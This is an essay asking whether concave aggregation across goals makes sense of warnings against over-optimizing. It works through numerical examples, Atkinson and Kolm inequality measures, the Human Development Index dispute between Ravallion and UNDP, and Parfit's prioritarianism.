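# Does concave aggregation across goals give "do not over-optimize" a coherent meaning?

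## What over-optimizing could mean, and what a concave rule does

To optimize is to search the available options for the one that scores highest on some measure of how good they are. Engineers optimize the weight of a bridge, investors the return on a portfolio, and AI developers the reward on which they train a model. People also warn against over-optimizing, and they are often plainly right in the particular case, but it is harder to say what the warning means. *Don't over-optimize things*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, starts from the ordinary definition of optimizing, "to make something as good as possible", and concedes that this is hard to argue with. If the score is right, someone who stops short of the highest score has done worse than they could have. If the score is wrong, they can correct it and then maximize the corrected score. Either way, it seems that "too much"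 optimization doesn't refer to anything.

We may not be able to correct the score, though. Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* describes a dilemma in applying decision theory, the formal study of rational choice. A score that captures everything that matters is usually too complicated to write down, but a simple score leaves things out, and maximizing it eventually does harm under plausible conditions. This gives "do not over-optimize" one meaning, for scores that are wrong in ways nobody knows how to fix.

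Another proposal is that the fault lies in how people add up several goals, which is a more tractable problem. The proposed rule is to score each goal with diminishing returns, so that extra gains on a goal already doing well count for less, and then maximize the total. Anyone who follows this rule is still fully maximizing. Whether the rule makes sense of the warning against over-optimizing depends on what the warning means, because "over-optimizing" covers at least three different mistakes.

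*Fixation* is pursuing one goal while neglecting the rest. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, gave an example to the careers organisation 80,000 Hours in 2023. Someone takes up running and gets fitter, happier and faster. If they then become willing to give up anything for a faster time, they keep getting faster, but their relationships and career suffer. Ord's explanation is that people tend to make the improvements that require little sacrifice first, so the remaining ones make them only slightly faster and do a lot of harm to the rest of their lives.

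A different mistake is *excess*, which means pushing a goal past the point where more of it does any good. A pot plant needs water, but a gardener who waters it ten times a day will rot its roots, even if they neglect nothing else.

*Proxy failure* is pushing an imperfect measure until it no longer tracks what it stood for. Ord's example is a government target for hospital waiting times, which works well at first but then leads staff to sacrifice quality of care to see patients faster. AI researchers usually have this sense in mind. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) applies the term overoptimization to cases where people push a metric so hard that further optimizing is "ineffective or harmful", and OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* warns developers who rely on a proxy objective "not to optimize it too much". Taken literally, Manheim and Garrabrant's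 wording also covers the gardener, who could be described as using litres of water as a poor measure of the plant's health, so the border between the two senses is not sharp. But the gardener can find out how much water is enough and write that into the score, while the hospital's managers may have no good measure of care to write in.

The main example in *Don't over-optimize things* shows how the senses of over-optimizing can overlap. Alice, an executive late for a meeting in a nearby city, asks her assistant Bob to get her there as fast as possible. A taxi takes about 90 minutes. Bob finds a helicopter that takes 65, then a driver willing to speed who takes 60, and ends up planning to clear the street as a runway for a private jet, from which Alice will parachute onto the hotel roof. One can describe this as a fixation on speed at the expense of money, safety and the law, or say that travel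 time was a bad proxy for what Alice wanted. It matters whether Bob could have listed the other goals, because if so, he can put them into the score and apply a rule for adding up goals.

The essay's remedies are to think harder about the purpose and to optimize less hard. The literature on the second remedy includes *Unforeseen maximum*, an Alignment Forum article that describes "mild optimization" as not pushing all the way to the maximum. The article adds that this is not enough alone, since a policy can count as adequate without being good. Stopping rules are a separate idea from diminishing returns, though people recommend both as forms of moderation.

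### Adding up goals

A *goal level* is a number for how well someone is meeting one goal, before any transformation, such as pounds in the bank or points on a wellbeing questionnaire. *Linear aggregation* multiplies each goal level by a fixed weight and adds up the results, so a one-unit gain in a goal counts the same whatever that goal's current level. *Concave aggregation* applies a function with diminishing returns to each goal level, then adds up the results.

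A function is concave when a straight line joining any two points of its graph never rises above the graph. If the line runs strictly below the graph between the two points, each further unit adds less than the one before. For example, the first unit of a goal raises the square root from 0 to 1, but raising it from 1 to 2 takes three more units. With logarithms, every doubling adds the same amount, so going from 10 to 20 adds only as much as going from 1 to 2. When two goals trade one for one, shifting a little from the better-served goal to the worse-served one therefore raises the concave total but leaves the equally weighted linear total unchanged. With a single goal, such as money, the transformation doesn't change the choice, because the option with the most money also has the largest square root of money.

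Both functions belong to a family that economists and engineers use for dividing goods among people. *Fairness through Social Welfare Optimization* (2021) gives the formula, here with $u_i$ for the level of goal $i$:

$$W_\varepsilon = \frac{1}{1-\varepsilon}\sum_i u_i^{\,1-\varepsilon} \;\;(\varepsilon \neq 1), \qquad W_1 = \sum_i \log u_i$$

The parameter ε, called the *inequality aversion*, sets how strongly the rule favours the goal that is doing worst. Engineers usually write it as α, and the Atkinson index of income inequality uses the same parameter. Setting ε to 0 gives the plain sum, 1/2 gives a sum of square roots (multiplied by two, which changes no ranking), and 1 gives a sum of logarithms. As ε grows without limit, only the lowest goal level counts.

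Suppose someone has ten hours to divide between paid work and rest. Each hour of work yields 2 units of money (M), and each hour of rest yields 1 unit of wellbeing (W). Under linear aggregation with equal weights, the best split is the one that maximizes M + W. Moving an hour from rest to work always adds 2 to M and subtracts 1 from W, so the best split is ten hours of work, with M = 20 and W = 0.

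With square roots, the gain from an extra hour depends on the current level. Work raises √M at a rate of 1/√M per hour, and rest raises √W at a rate of 1/(2√W). At the best split these rates are equal, since otherwise moving some time from one activity to the other would raise the total. This makes M four times W. Using all ten hours means M/2 + W = 10, so the best choice is about (13.3, 3.3). For logarithms the rates are 2/M and 1/W, so M is twice W, at (10, 5). The general solution is M/W = 2^(1/ε). As ε rises, the ratio falls towards 1 and the choice approaches (6.7, 6.7), the point that maximizes the lower of the two levels.

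| Rule | ε | Hours of work | Money, wellbeing | Linear total | Price of balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | 0 | 10 | 20, 0 | 20 | 0% |
| Square roots | 1/2 | 6.7 | 13.3, 3.3 | 16.7 | 16.7% |
| Logarithms | 1 | 5 | 10, 5 | 15 | 25% |
| Lowest level | ∞ | 3.3 | 6.7, 6.7 | 13.3 | 33.3% |

The arithmetic alone does not show that (20, 0) is a mistake, though most people would call a life with money and no wellbeing one. *When Goodharting is optimal*, an essay on how optimizers go to extremes, argues that if our preferences really were linear, we would have nothing to fear from an all-or-nothing outcome. In its example, a robot can earn reward on either of two squares. It does best to stay on one square forever if rewards are linear, but to keep going back to both if returns diminish even mildly. The essay suggests that the first result alarms us because we know our own values are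 not linear, and a universe with twice as much friendship and no fun is no substitute for one with both. On this view, (20, 0) is wrong only because the plain sum misdescribed what the person wanted.

### Waste, and the price of balance

The point (8, 4) is worse than (10, 5) on both goals. It takes four hours of work and four of rest, which leaves two hours unused. It still looks moderate because it has the same two-to-one ratio as the logarithmic choice.

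The *Pareto frontier* is the set of options where raising any goal means lowering another. Here it is the straight line from (20, 0) to (0, 10), which contains every split that uses all ten hours. *Underperformance* is choosing an option below the frontier, where one could raise some goal without lowering the others. One example is (8, 4), which is wasteful even if someone defends it as "not over-optimizing."

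A concave rule never leads to this if its function is strictly increasing, meaning that more of any goal always raises the score. Square roots and logarithms qualify because they keep rising, though ever more slowly. For any option below the frontier, some other available option has at least as much of every goal and more of one, so the rule scores that other option higher. Teoh, Varakantham and Vamplew (2025), in *On Generalization Across Environments In Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, make the same point about artificial agents, stating that the set of undominated policies contains the best one for whatever increasing function a user has.

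Maximizing the lowest level does not quite qualify. Extra money on top of (6.7, 6.7) would leave the lowest level unchanged, so in problems where extra money came free, the rule could rank a wasteful option equal to an efficient one. The usual fix is to break ties by the second-lowest level, then the third-lowest, and so on.

The option that a concave rule ranks highest avoids waste, but further down the ranking the rule can place a wasteful option above an efficient one. For example, the square-root total is about 4.8 for the wasteful option (8, 4) and about 4.5 for the efficient option (20, 0). If those were the only two options, a person using square roots would choose (8, 4), which would then be on the frontier of that smaller set. Given the whole range of splits, they would choose (13.3, 3.3).

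The concave choices give a lower linear total. The *price of balance* is this loss as a share of the largest attainable linear total. With logarithms the total is 15 where 20 was possible, so the price is 25 percent. The idea adapts the "price of fairness", which Bertsimas, Farias and Trichakis introduced in 2011 for dividing resources among people. Cao, Ding and Granot (2023) worked it out more exactly in *Tight Bounds for The Price of Fairness*. They proved that two people who could each reach the same maximum lose at most 6.7 percent of the total under the logarithmic rule if the set of possible outcomes is convex (any mixture of two possible outcomes is also possible).

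The loss is far larger in the ten-hour example because the goals have different maxima, 20 for money and 10 for wellbeing. Cao and colleagues found that the worst-case loss grows as the maxima spread apart. If an hour of work pays k units instead of 2, the logarithmic rule still splits the hours evenly and loses (k − 1)/(2k) of the maximum total, which is 45 percent when k is 10 and never reaches half. Maximizing the lowest level loses (k − 1)/(k + 1), already 82 percent when k is 10, because nearly all the hours go to the goal that gains least per hour. With many goals and very unequal maxima, even the logarithmic rule can lose almost the entire total in Cao and colleagues' worst cases.

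These percentages measure the loss in linear total, which someone who favours a concave rule doesn't accept as the right measure. Under the sum of logarithms, (20, 0) is the worst possible outcome, because its score is negative infinity. The percentages are still useful because they show how much linear total the concave rule gives up for balance, and a reader can then ask whether the balance is worth that much.

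*Balancing Fairness and Efficiency in Energy Resource Allocations* (2024) describes the same path for an aggregator dividing a surplus among energy users. The best allocation is on the Pareto frontier at every value of the parameter, and raising the parameter moves it along the frontier from the largest sum towards the highest minimum. Every choice of ε therefore gives an efficient allocation, so efficiency alone is no reason to prefer one value to another.

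### Straight and curved frontiers

The plain sum went to a corner partly because of the shape of the frontier. On a straight frontier, gaining one unit of wellbeing always means giving up two units of money. The linear rule also trades wellbeing against money at a fixed rate. If the two rates differ and the first step along the frontier is worthwhile, so is every later step in the same direction, and the best point is an endpoint. No weight on wellbeing makes (10, 5) the unique best point. At a weight of 1.9 the best point is still (20, 0), at 2.1 it jumps to (0, 10), and at exactly 2 every point on the line ties.

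When the frontier bulges outwards, even a plain sum can favour balance. Neth gives an example with two features, happiness x and beauty y, where the attainable combinations satisfy 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20 and neither feature is below zero. This constraint already builds in diminishing returns, since each further unit of happiness uses up more of the 20 than the last. Maximizing happiness alone gives about (4.25, 0), while the plain sum is highest at about (3.32, 3.32). Because the set-up is symmetrical, scores that use square roots or logarithms pick the same point, so choosing balance doesn't reduce the sum.

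The textbook *Multicriteria Optimization and Decision Making* (2024) states the theorem that, on a frontier of this kind, every point where the trade-offs stay finite is optimal for some set of positive weights. *When Goodharting is optimal* points out that a slightly wrong weight shifts the outcome only slightly on a rounded frontier, but can move it from one end to the other on a flat one.

Some frontiers sag inwards, for instance where each of two careers rewards full-time commitment and a half-and-half life does badly at both. Here linear aggregation reaches only the endpoints, whatever the weights. *Comparing Scalar Objective Functions for Multi-Criteria Engineering Optimization* (2026) swept the settings of several scoring rules across such a frontier and found that the weighted sum switched between the two ends, while three other kinds of rule could select points in between. (Engineers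 often minimize costs where economists maximize benefits, and so both this study and the textbook call the sagging frontier "concave".)

When a frontier bows toward the origin, diminishing returns in the score can make a middle point the best choice, but only if they are strong enough. For example, the frontier √M + √W = 4 runs from (16, 0) through (4, 4) to (0, 16). The plain sum is highest at either end, where it is 16. The sum of square roots is the same everywhere on the curve, so it doesn't favor any point. The sum of logarithms is highest at (4, 4), where the plain sum is 8, 50 percent below its maximum. Any ε below one half favors the ends again, so the advice to "use a concave rule" is incomplete unless it specifies how concave the rule should be and for what frontier.

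### Five tests

Whether a concave rule gives "do not over-optimize" a coherent meaning depends on the answers to five questions that apply to any version of the rule.

1. Does the rule say more than "maximize something else"? Neth notes that an agent who obeys the axioms of decision theory is guaranteed to maximize some function, with no restriction on what that function is. Almost any behaviour that looks restrained will therefore maximize something. A concave rule needs independent support, such as a reason to think that the goals really do have diminishing returns.

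2. Does it avoid waste? The proof above covers a strictly increasing function and an agent who finds the exact maximum. It does not cover functions that level off or turn downwards, nor agents that search badly.

3. Does it survive a change of units? Someone who rescales the wellbeing questionnaire so that an hour of rest yields 3 points instead of 1 has changed nothing about the person's life, yet the plain sum now recommends ten hours of rest. For a concave rule one has to ask both about stretching a scale, as here, and about moving its zero point.

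4. Does it behave sensibly under risk? Imagine a coin toss between (20, 0) and (0, 10). One can average each goal first and then apply the concave function (*ex ante*), in which case the toss counts as exactly as good as a certain (10, 5). Or one can apply the function to each possible outcome and then average (*ex post*), and with square roots the toss scores 3.8 against 5.4 for the certain (10, 5). Teoh and colleagues point out that for any non-linear function the two orders generally recommend different policies. A defender of the rule has to choose one, and live with its advice about gambles.

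5. Does it help when a goal is missing or badly measured? Perhaps the hours of paid work also wear away a friendship, and nobody has given friendship a goal level. Or the wellbeing questionnaire picks up cheerfulness and little else. The square roots and logarithms apply to the numbers someone has supplied, and it takes a separate argument, or an experiment, to find out what happens to everything those numbers leave out.

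## Atkinson's inequality index and the Human Development Index

The power functions in the last section come from the study of income inequality, where all the terms in the sum are in the same currency. The most widely used measure of inequality is the Gini index, which dates from 1914. Creedy (2021), in *Comparing Income Distributions Using Atkinson's Measure of Inequality*, points out that people still report it with almost no mention of the value judgement behind it. The British economist Tony Atkinson, in *On the measurement of inequality* (1970), put the value judgement into the formula, where anyone can see and change it. In a tribute after Atkinson's death, Aaberge (2017) and sixteen other economists credit the paper with radically changing how economists think about measuring inequality, though they add that Serge-Christophe Kolm had reached similar ideas independently.

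Suppose a judge scores an income distribution by applying one of these functions to each person's income and averaging the results. For any uneven distribution there is some income which, if everyone had it, would get exactly the same score. This is the *equally distributed equivalent*. Because the function is concave, the equivalent is below average income unless everyone already earns the same, and the Atkinson index is the gap between the two as a share of the average:

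$$y_{e} = \left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_i y_i^{\,1-\varepsilon}\right)^{1/(1-\varepsilon)} \qquad A_\varepsilon = 1 - \frac{y_{e}}{\bar y}$$

Here $y_i$ is the income of person $i$ and $\bar y$ is the average income. The first formula is undefined when ε is 1, so the geometric mean (the nth root of the product of n incomes) replaces it.

If three people earn 10, 20 and 40 thousand pounds, their average income is 23.3 thousand. At ε = 1 the equivalent is the cube root of 8,000, which is 20, so the index is 1 − 20/23.3, or 0.14. At ε = 2 the equivalent falls to 17.1 and the index rises to 0.27. A judge would therefore accept the loss of 14 percent of all income at ε = 1, or 27 percent at ε = 2, if the rest were shared equally.

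The index should not be the target. If three people each earn 5 thousand, the index is zero, its best possible value, but all three are worse off than before. The judge's score rises with the equivalent income, which equals average income multiplied by one minus the index, so growth can make up for inequality. In Creedy's example, a rise in the index from 0.25 to 0.30 cancels out growth of about 7 percent in average income. Someone balancing goals would make the corresponding mistake by minimizing imbalance, which can lead to the kind of waste that a concave rule avoids.

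### Choosing ε with a leaky bucket

The choice of ε can change which of two groups counts as more unequal. Suppose one group has incomes of 10, 25 and 25, and another has 14, 14 and 32, so both average 20. At ε = 1/2 the first group is slightly less unequal (0.038 against 0.041), but at ε = 2 the second group is less unequal (0.138 against 0.167), because a higher ε gives more weight to the person with an income of 10. Creedy reports that Atkinson found the same effect in real data, where the ranking of countries changed substantially as ε rose.

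Atkinson proposed a thought experiment to help people choose ε. A judge takes a pound from a richer person, carries it to a poorer one in a leaky bucket, and decides how much can leak before it would have been better to leave the money where it was. If the richer person earns $k$ times as much as the poorer, at least $k^{-\varepsilon}$ of the pound must arrive. When one person earns twice as much as the other, a judge with ε = 0.2 needs about 87 pence to arrive, a judge with ε = 1 needs 50 pence, and a judge with ε = 2 needs 25 pence.

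Someone who thinks a 75 percent leak is too much in that case has an ε below 2. Larger income gaps are worth trying too, because the answers soon become extreme. If one person earns ten times as much as the other, a judge with ε = 2 approves of the transfer even if 98 of the 100 pence leak away. Creedy complains that even professional economists still report the index at completely inappropriate values of ε.

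### Replacing people with goals

The same mathematics can be applied to goals instead of people, leaving aside whether the moral case for favouring the worst-off person carries over to goals. Incomes share a unit, so switching from pounds to pence multiplies every income, the equivalent and the average by 100, and the index stays the same at every ε. Money, health and safety have no common unit, so someone can change the scale of one without changing the others.

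In the ten-hour example, where an hour of work yields 2 units of money and an hour of rest yields 1 unit of wellbeing, the best split at ε = 2 is about 4.1 hours of work. If the unit of money changes from pounds to pence, an hour of work yields 200 units and the best split drops to about 0.7 hours of work, even though nothing else has changed. The table gives the best number of work hours for other values of ε.

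| ε | Hours of work, money in pounds | Hours of work, money in pence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 1/2 | 6.7 | 9.95 |
| 1 | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | 4.1 | 0.7 |
| ∞ | 3.3 | 0.05 |

Switching to pence makes the person work more if ε is below 1 and less if ε is above 1, because multiplying a goal level by $c$ multiplies its term in the score by $c^{1-\varepsilon}$. At ε = 1/2 the money term becomes 10 times as large, as if money mattered ten times as much to the person. At ε = 2 it shrinks to a hundredth of its size. With a high ε, the rule gives most weight to whichever goal has the lowest number, and a modest income is a very high number in pence.

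The logarithmic rule is the exception, because the logarithm of 100M is the logarithm of M plus a constant, and adding a constant to every option's score doesn't change which option is best. Equivalently, the geometric mean of every option goes up by the same factor. For other values of ε, one can cancel the effect of changing the unit by adjusting the weights (at ε = 2, by giving money a hundred times its old weight), but then nobody can interpret a weight without knowing the unit.

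The leaky bucket also needs rewording, because health isn't measured in pence and so can't receive 50 pence of a pound taken from money. With equally weighted logarithms, we can ask instead whether a 1 percent gain on one goal makes up for a 1 percent loss on another. Under the logarithmic rule it does, at every level of both goals. Someone who disagrees for some pair of goals can change the weights, but if their answer depends on how well the goals are doing, logarithms are the wrong function.

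Even with logarithms, a change of units leaves only the ranking of options unchanged. At the choice (10, 5), the Atkinson index is 0.06 with money in pounds and 0.86 with money in pence, because it relies on an average, and the average of 1,000 pence and 5 points of wellbeing is meaningless. The price of balance also depends on the units, rising from 25 percent in pounds to almost 50 percent in pence for the same five hours of work.

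### Moving the zero

Suppose every answer on the wellbeing questionnaire scores 5 points more, so the scale runs from 5 to 15 instead of from 0 to 10. Under the logarithmic rule, the best split moves from 5 hours of work to 7.5. If the scale runs from 10 to 20, the best split is 10 hours of work and no rest, as the plain sum recommended. With 10 points guaranteed, wellbeing is never low enough for an hour of rest to be worth the lost pay.

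A logarithmic rule therefore needs a meaningful zero for each goal. Zero must also be a level that nobody would accept for any gain in the other goals, because the logarithm falls without limit as a goal level approaches it. That may be right for food. It is less plausible for savings, since many people get by with none and some get by in debt, where the logarithm is undefined.

Kolm's index, from 1976, seems to offer a way out. As Creedy notes, one can build measures like Atkinson's in which absolute differences between incomes matter rather than ratios, and Kolm's is the standard one. It replaces the power function with an exponential:

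$$K_\alpha = \bar y - y_e, \qquad y_e = -\frac{1}{\alpha}\log\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_i e^{-\alpha y_i}\right)$$

In Kolm's index, the parameter α has the same role as ε in Atkinson's, and the result is an amount of money instead of a share. For incomes of 10, 20 and 40 thousand pounds, with α = 0.1, it is 5.8 thousand pounds. If everyone gets 10 thousand more, Kolm's index stays at 5.8, while Atkinson's at ε = 1 falls from 0.14 to 0.07. If everyone's income doubles, Atkinson's index stays the same and Kolm's almost triples, to 17.

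Kolm's rule gives the same result after a shift in the zero only if every goal shifts by the same amount. With α = 0.2, the best split in the ten-hour example is about 4.5 hours of work. It stays the same if money and wellbeing both gain 5 points, but rises to 6.2 hours if only wellbeing does. Changing the unit for one goal also changes the best split.

If shifting the zero of each goal's scale separately never changes a smooth rule's rankings, the rule must be a weighted sum. Such shifts can turn any combination of levels into any other, so the goals must trade off at the same rate everywhere. But a weighted sum's rankings can change when one goal is measured in different units. The only smooth rules whose rankings stay the same under both kinds of change depend on a single goal, which is fixation. Balancing unlike goals therefore requires settling some facts about their scales first, and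 with logarithms those facts are the zeros.

### Three goals for a country

The United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) has had to settle them in public. Its Human Development Index (HDI) scores countries on health, education and income. Until 2010 the score was the simple average of an index for each, and since then it has been the geometric mean. In the notation of UNDP's *Human Development Report 2025 technical notes* (2025),

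$$I = \frac{\text{actual value} - \text{minimum value}}{\text{maximum value} - \text{minimum value}}, \qquad \text{HDI} = (I_{\text{Health}} \cdot I_{\text{Education}} \cdot I_{\text{Income}})^{1/3}$$

The scale for life expectancy runs from 20 to 85 years. Education is the simple average of two indices, one for the years of schooling a child can expect (0 to 18) and one for the years adults have had (0 to 15). The income scale runs from $100 to $75,000 per person, and UNDP takes logarithms of the minimum, the maximum and the country's own income before applying the formula. UNDP calls the minimum values "the natural zeros" and gives a reason for each. For instance, no country in the twentieth century had a life expectancy below 20, and societies can subsist without formal education.

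India is a good example because it has just entered UNDP's category of high human development, which starts at 0.700. Open Magazine's *What Does India's New HDI Status Mean?* (2026) gives the figures for 2025: a life expectancy of 72.5 years, 13 expected and 7.3 actual years of schooling, and an income of $10,332 per person. On the scales above, these give 0.808 for health, 0.604 for education and 0.701 for income. Their geometric mean is 0.699, which differs from the official 0.700 presumably because of rounding. Their simple average would be 0.704.

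So the concave rule lowers India's HDI by about 0.005, or 0.7 percent. That is small, but the HDI changes slowly. According to UNDP's *Human Development Report 2026* (2026), the global index rose by about 0.005 a year before 2020 and by only 0.001 in 2025.

UNDP made the change mainly because a simple average makes the three dimensions perfect substitutes. A country could make up for any fall in its health index with an equal rise in its income index, however bad its health already was. Under the geometric mean, a gain in the weakest dimension raises the HDI most. A gain of 0.01 in India's education index now adds 0.0039 to its HDI, while the same gain in health adds 0.0029. Under a simple average, either gain would add 0.0033. UNDP still uses a simple average within the education index because many developing countries have adults with little schooling and are eager to get all their children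 into school.

Another advantage of the geometric mean is that the maximum values matter less. If UNDP raised its target for life expectancy from 85 to 90, the health index of every country below 85 would shrink by the same factor, and the ranking of those countries would not change. Under the simple average, the same revision would reduce the weight of health.

Which dimension counts as the weakest still depends on how each one is scaled. India's weakest is education, but only because UNDP takes the logarithm of income, on the grounds that each extra dollar does less to expand what people can do and be. Without the logarithm, India's income index would be 0.137, by far the lowest of the three, and a small gain in it would raise the geometric mean more than the same gain in either of the others.

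The Human Development Index has a ceiling on income of $75,000 a head, above which more income adds nothing to a country's score. Nine countries were above it in 2023. The ceiling, not the logarithm, is what stops the index from rewarding excess income. It also means that the score is no longer strictly increasing, so two countries above the ceiling can tie even if one is richer and the other is no better in any respect.

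### What a year of life is worth

Martin Ravallion, then director of research at the World Bank, objected to the new formula as soon as UNDP published it. The method in Ravallion (2012), *Troubling tradeoffs in the Human Development Index*, which first circulated as a working paper in 2010, is to ask how much extra income would raise a country's HDI by as much as one more year of life expectancy. For small changes the formula above gives

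$$\text{value of a year} = \frac{Y \log(Y/Y_0)}{L - 20}$$

where $Y$ is income a head, $Y_0$ the zero of the income scale and $L$ life expectancy. In Zimbabwe, the poorest country in the 2010 index, the answer was $0.51, less than 0.3 percent of average income. Ravallion drew the consequence in an article for VoxEU, *Valuing longevity in the Human Development Index*: if a policy in Zimbabwe raised income by 52 cents a head each year and cut average life expectancy by a year, the index would record it as progress. At the other end, a country with an income of $79,000 and a life expectancy of 76 would have come out at about $8,700.

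Ravallion blamed the geometric mean, which lowered the value of longevity in all but eight of the 169 countries. The same calculation on recent figures can show how much of the problem the geometric mean explains. The figures for Benin come from UNDP's technical notes, those for India are the ones used above, and those for Kuwait come from UNDP's *Human Development Report 2025* (2025).

| Country and year | Life expectancy | Income a head | Value of a year, geometric mean | Value of a year, simple average |
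|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benin, 2023 | 60.8 | $3,806 | $340 | $390 |
| India, 2025 | 72.5 | $10,332 | $910 | $1,050 |
| Kuwait, 2023 | 80.4 | $56,612 | $5,940 | $5,770 |

With a simple average, a year of life is worth 10.2 percent of income in every country below the ceilings, so it is worth 15 times as much in Kuwait as in Benin. The geometric mean multiplies each country's value by the ratio of its income index to its health index, which widens the gap to about 17 times. Most of the disparity between these countries therefore comes from the logarithm of income and would remain if UNDP went back to the simple average.

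Zimbabwe is different because its income index was close to zero. In 2010 the zero for income was $163, the lowest national figure on record, and Zimbabwe's income was about $176, with a life expectancy of 47. A concave rule gives very high priority to raising a goal that is near zero. The simple average would have valued a year of life there at about $18. Keeping the geometric mean but moving the zero to $100, where UNDP has it now, gives $3.70. So the figure of 51 cents depends heavily on where UNDP happened to start its income scale.

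The starting point of the life expectancy scale has a similar but milder effect. India's $910 would be $660 if the scale started at 0 years and $1,470 if it started at 40.

Ravallion also thought the index valued schooling too highly, at many times its economic return. With India's figures, the index makes an extra year of schooling for the average adult worth about $2,640 of income per person, nearly three times as much as an extra year of life.

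### UNDP's reply

Francisco Rodríguez, head of research at the UNDP office that produces the index, first answered the critics in a blog post, *What the New HDI tells us about Africa* (Rodríguez, 2010). Rodríguez argued that the formula should be judged on whether it is sound, not on whether it makes a region look good. The new formula put sub-Saharan Africa's score at 62.3 percent of the world average, only slightly below the 64.1 percent that the old formula would have given. Rodríguez added that the critics had offered no ethical principles to replace UNDP's.

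Rodríguez held that it was "incorrect" to calculate the price of a year of life at all. *The HDI 2010* (Klugman, Rodríguez and Choi, 2011) gives UNDP's fuller defence, which rests on the premise that the index measures capabilities, meaning what people are able to do and be, and not how much they would pay for things. Income is in the index because of the capabilities it buys. A dollar buys far more capability in Zimbabwe than in Kuwait, so a year of life looks cheap in dollars in the poorer country even if nobody thinks the lives there matter less.

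Ravallion (2010), in *Human Development Index Debate Round 2*, found this puzzling, because Rodríguez had also faulted the old index for assuming constant trade-offs. If trade-offs are a reason to change the formula, they should also matter in judging the new one. Ravallion's objection seems right. UNDP can say that the dollar figures are not prices of human lives, but they follow from its own formula, and a finance ministry that wanted a higher score would have to use them. Ravallion (2011) allowed that growth might be the overwhelming need in Zimbabwe, but thought UNDP should then argue for that openly instead of leaving it as a possibly unintended result of how it built the index.

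Ravallion's proposed alternative was also concave. It built on a 2003 index by Satya Chakravarty, which raises each dimension to a power below one and then averages the results. The dispute was therefore over how concave the rule should be and on what scale, not over whether to return to the simple average. The choice has little effect on country rankings in practice. *Functionings, Capabilities and the 2010 Human Development Index* compared the rankings and found considerable agreement between them. Where they differed, it judged UNDP's version arguably closer to the index's purpose. The choice matters more to a government using the index to decide between a clinic and a road, because the trade-offs can differ severalfold between formulas that rank countries almost identically.

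### Inequality between people, inside each goal

UNDP also publishes an inequality-adjusted HDI, which uses Atkinson's measure for its original purpose of measuring inequality among people. For each dimension, UNDP computes the Atkinson index at ε = 1 across the population and reduces the country's score in that dimension by the same percentage. Then it takes the geometric mean of the three reduced scores. In Nepal in 2023, the reductions were 15 percent for health, 40 percent for education and 32 percent for income, which together lowered the HDI from 0.622 to 0.437.

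India's HDI falls by 30 percent in this way. Imbalance between the index's three dimensions lowers it by 0.7 percent at the same ε. The logarithmic rule imposes only a small penalty when the goal levels are between 0.6 and 0.8, as India's are, but a larger one across people, whose incomes and years of schooling are much further apart.

The problem of zeros also arises with schooling. Many adults have had no schooling, and a single zero makes the geometric mean zero, so UNDP adds one year to everybody's schooling before it measures inequality. For two adults with 0 and 8 years, the Atkinson index would be 1, the worst possible value. Adding one year gives them 1 and 9 years and lowers the index to 0.4. Adding half a year instead would give 0.54.

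The order of the steps also matters. UNDP adjusts each dimension for inequality between people before it combines the dimensions, so the result doesn't depend on whether the same people are short of everything. Suppose two villages have two people each. In the first, one person is healthy and educated and the other is neither. In the second, one person is healthy and the other is educated. Both villages get the same score, although the imbalance is between people in the first and within each person's life in the second. To tell them apart, UNDP would need health, schooling and income figures for the same individuals from a single survey, which many countries don't have.

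## Priority to the worst off, applied to goals

UNDP gives the two villages the same score, but many people would call the first one worse, because one of its residents is short of everything. *Prioritarianism* is a theory of why that matters. The Oxford philosopher Derek Parfit gave its best-known statement in a 1991 lecture, published as *Equality or Priority?* (Parfit, 1995): "Benefiting people matters more the worse off these people are."

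Parfit borrows an example from Thomas Nagel. A parent has one healthy child and one with a painful disability, and must choose between a city, where the disabled child can get treatment, and a suburb, where the healthy child would flourish. Parfit puts the healthy child's wellbeing at 20 in the city and 25 in the suburb, and the disabled child's at 10 in the city and 9 in the suburb. The suburb gives the larger sum, 34 against 30. A prioritarian can still choose the city, because they can hold that raising the disabled child from 9 to 10 matters more than raising the healthy child from 20 to 25.

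The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prioritarianism as a Theory of Value* (2025) defines prioritarianism as ranking outcomes by applying a strictly increasing, strictly concave function to each person's wellbeing and summing the results. This is the concave rule with people in place of goals. Parfit leaves the amount of priority to judgement, and choosing the city in Nagel's example requires giving the worse off a lot of it. On Parfit's figures, the suburb still scores higher under square roots or logarithms, and the city scores higher only when ε is about 1.9 or more.

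Parfit stipulates that every unit is an equally large benefit, whether it takes someone from 9 to 10 or from 99 to 100. He claims that an equal benefit matters less if it goes to someone better off or, in his phrase, that wellbeing has "diminishing marginal moral importance". This goes further than the familiar claim that a pound does more good for a poor person than for a rich one, which utilitarians, who want the largest sum of wellbeing, also accept.

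### Levelling down

Someone who thinks inequality is bad in itself would also have a reason to choose the city. Parfit separates the two views with cases where people become equal only because the better off lose something. If a disaster blinded everyone who could see, it would end the inequality between the sighted and the blind. Anyone who thinks inequality is bad in itself must accept that the disaster made things better in one way, even if it was terrible overall. Parfit calls this the *levelling-down objection*. Some egalitarians accept the implication, including Larry Temkin, whom Parfit quotes. Temkin thinks a world where only some people are blind is worse in one respect than a world where everyone is.

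Prioritarians don't have to accept it. They think it is bad that blind people are worse off than they might have been, regardless of how well off anyone else is. Parfit compares this to altitude. People high on a mountain find it hard to breathe, and would find it just as hard if nobody were lower down.

The two views can lead to the same choice in every case, but for different reasons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a theorem that any prioritarian ranking can also be written as total wellbeing minus a penalty for inequality.

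Levelling down looks even stranger with goals. Suppose the person who chose (10, 5) in the ten-hour example, with 10 units of money and 5 of wellbeing, loses half the money. The two goals are now balanced at 5 each, but it is hard to see anything good about that. Any reason to look after the worse-served goal must be that its level is low, not that another goal's level is higher. Under a concave rule, an extra unit of wellbeing at level 5 adds the same amount to the score whether the person has 10 units of money or 1,000, so "balance" is a slightly misleading name for what the rule promotes.

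That independence, which philosophers call *separability*, is one of the axioms behind the prioritarian formula. It requires that the ranking of two outcomes not depend on how well off the unaffected people are. Parfit argued for it in an earlier book on the grounds that research on the ancient Egyptians can't be relevant to whether we should have children. Separability is much less plausible among the goals of one person. For example, a free evening may be worth more to someone who has friends to spend it with.

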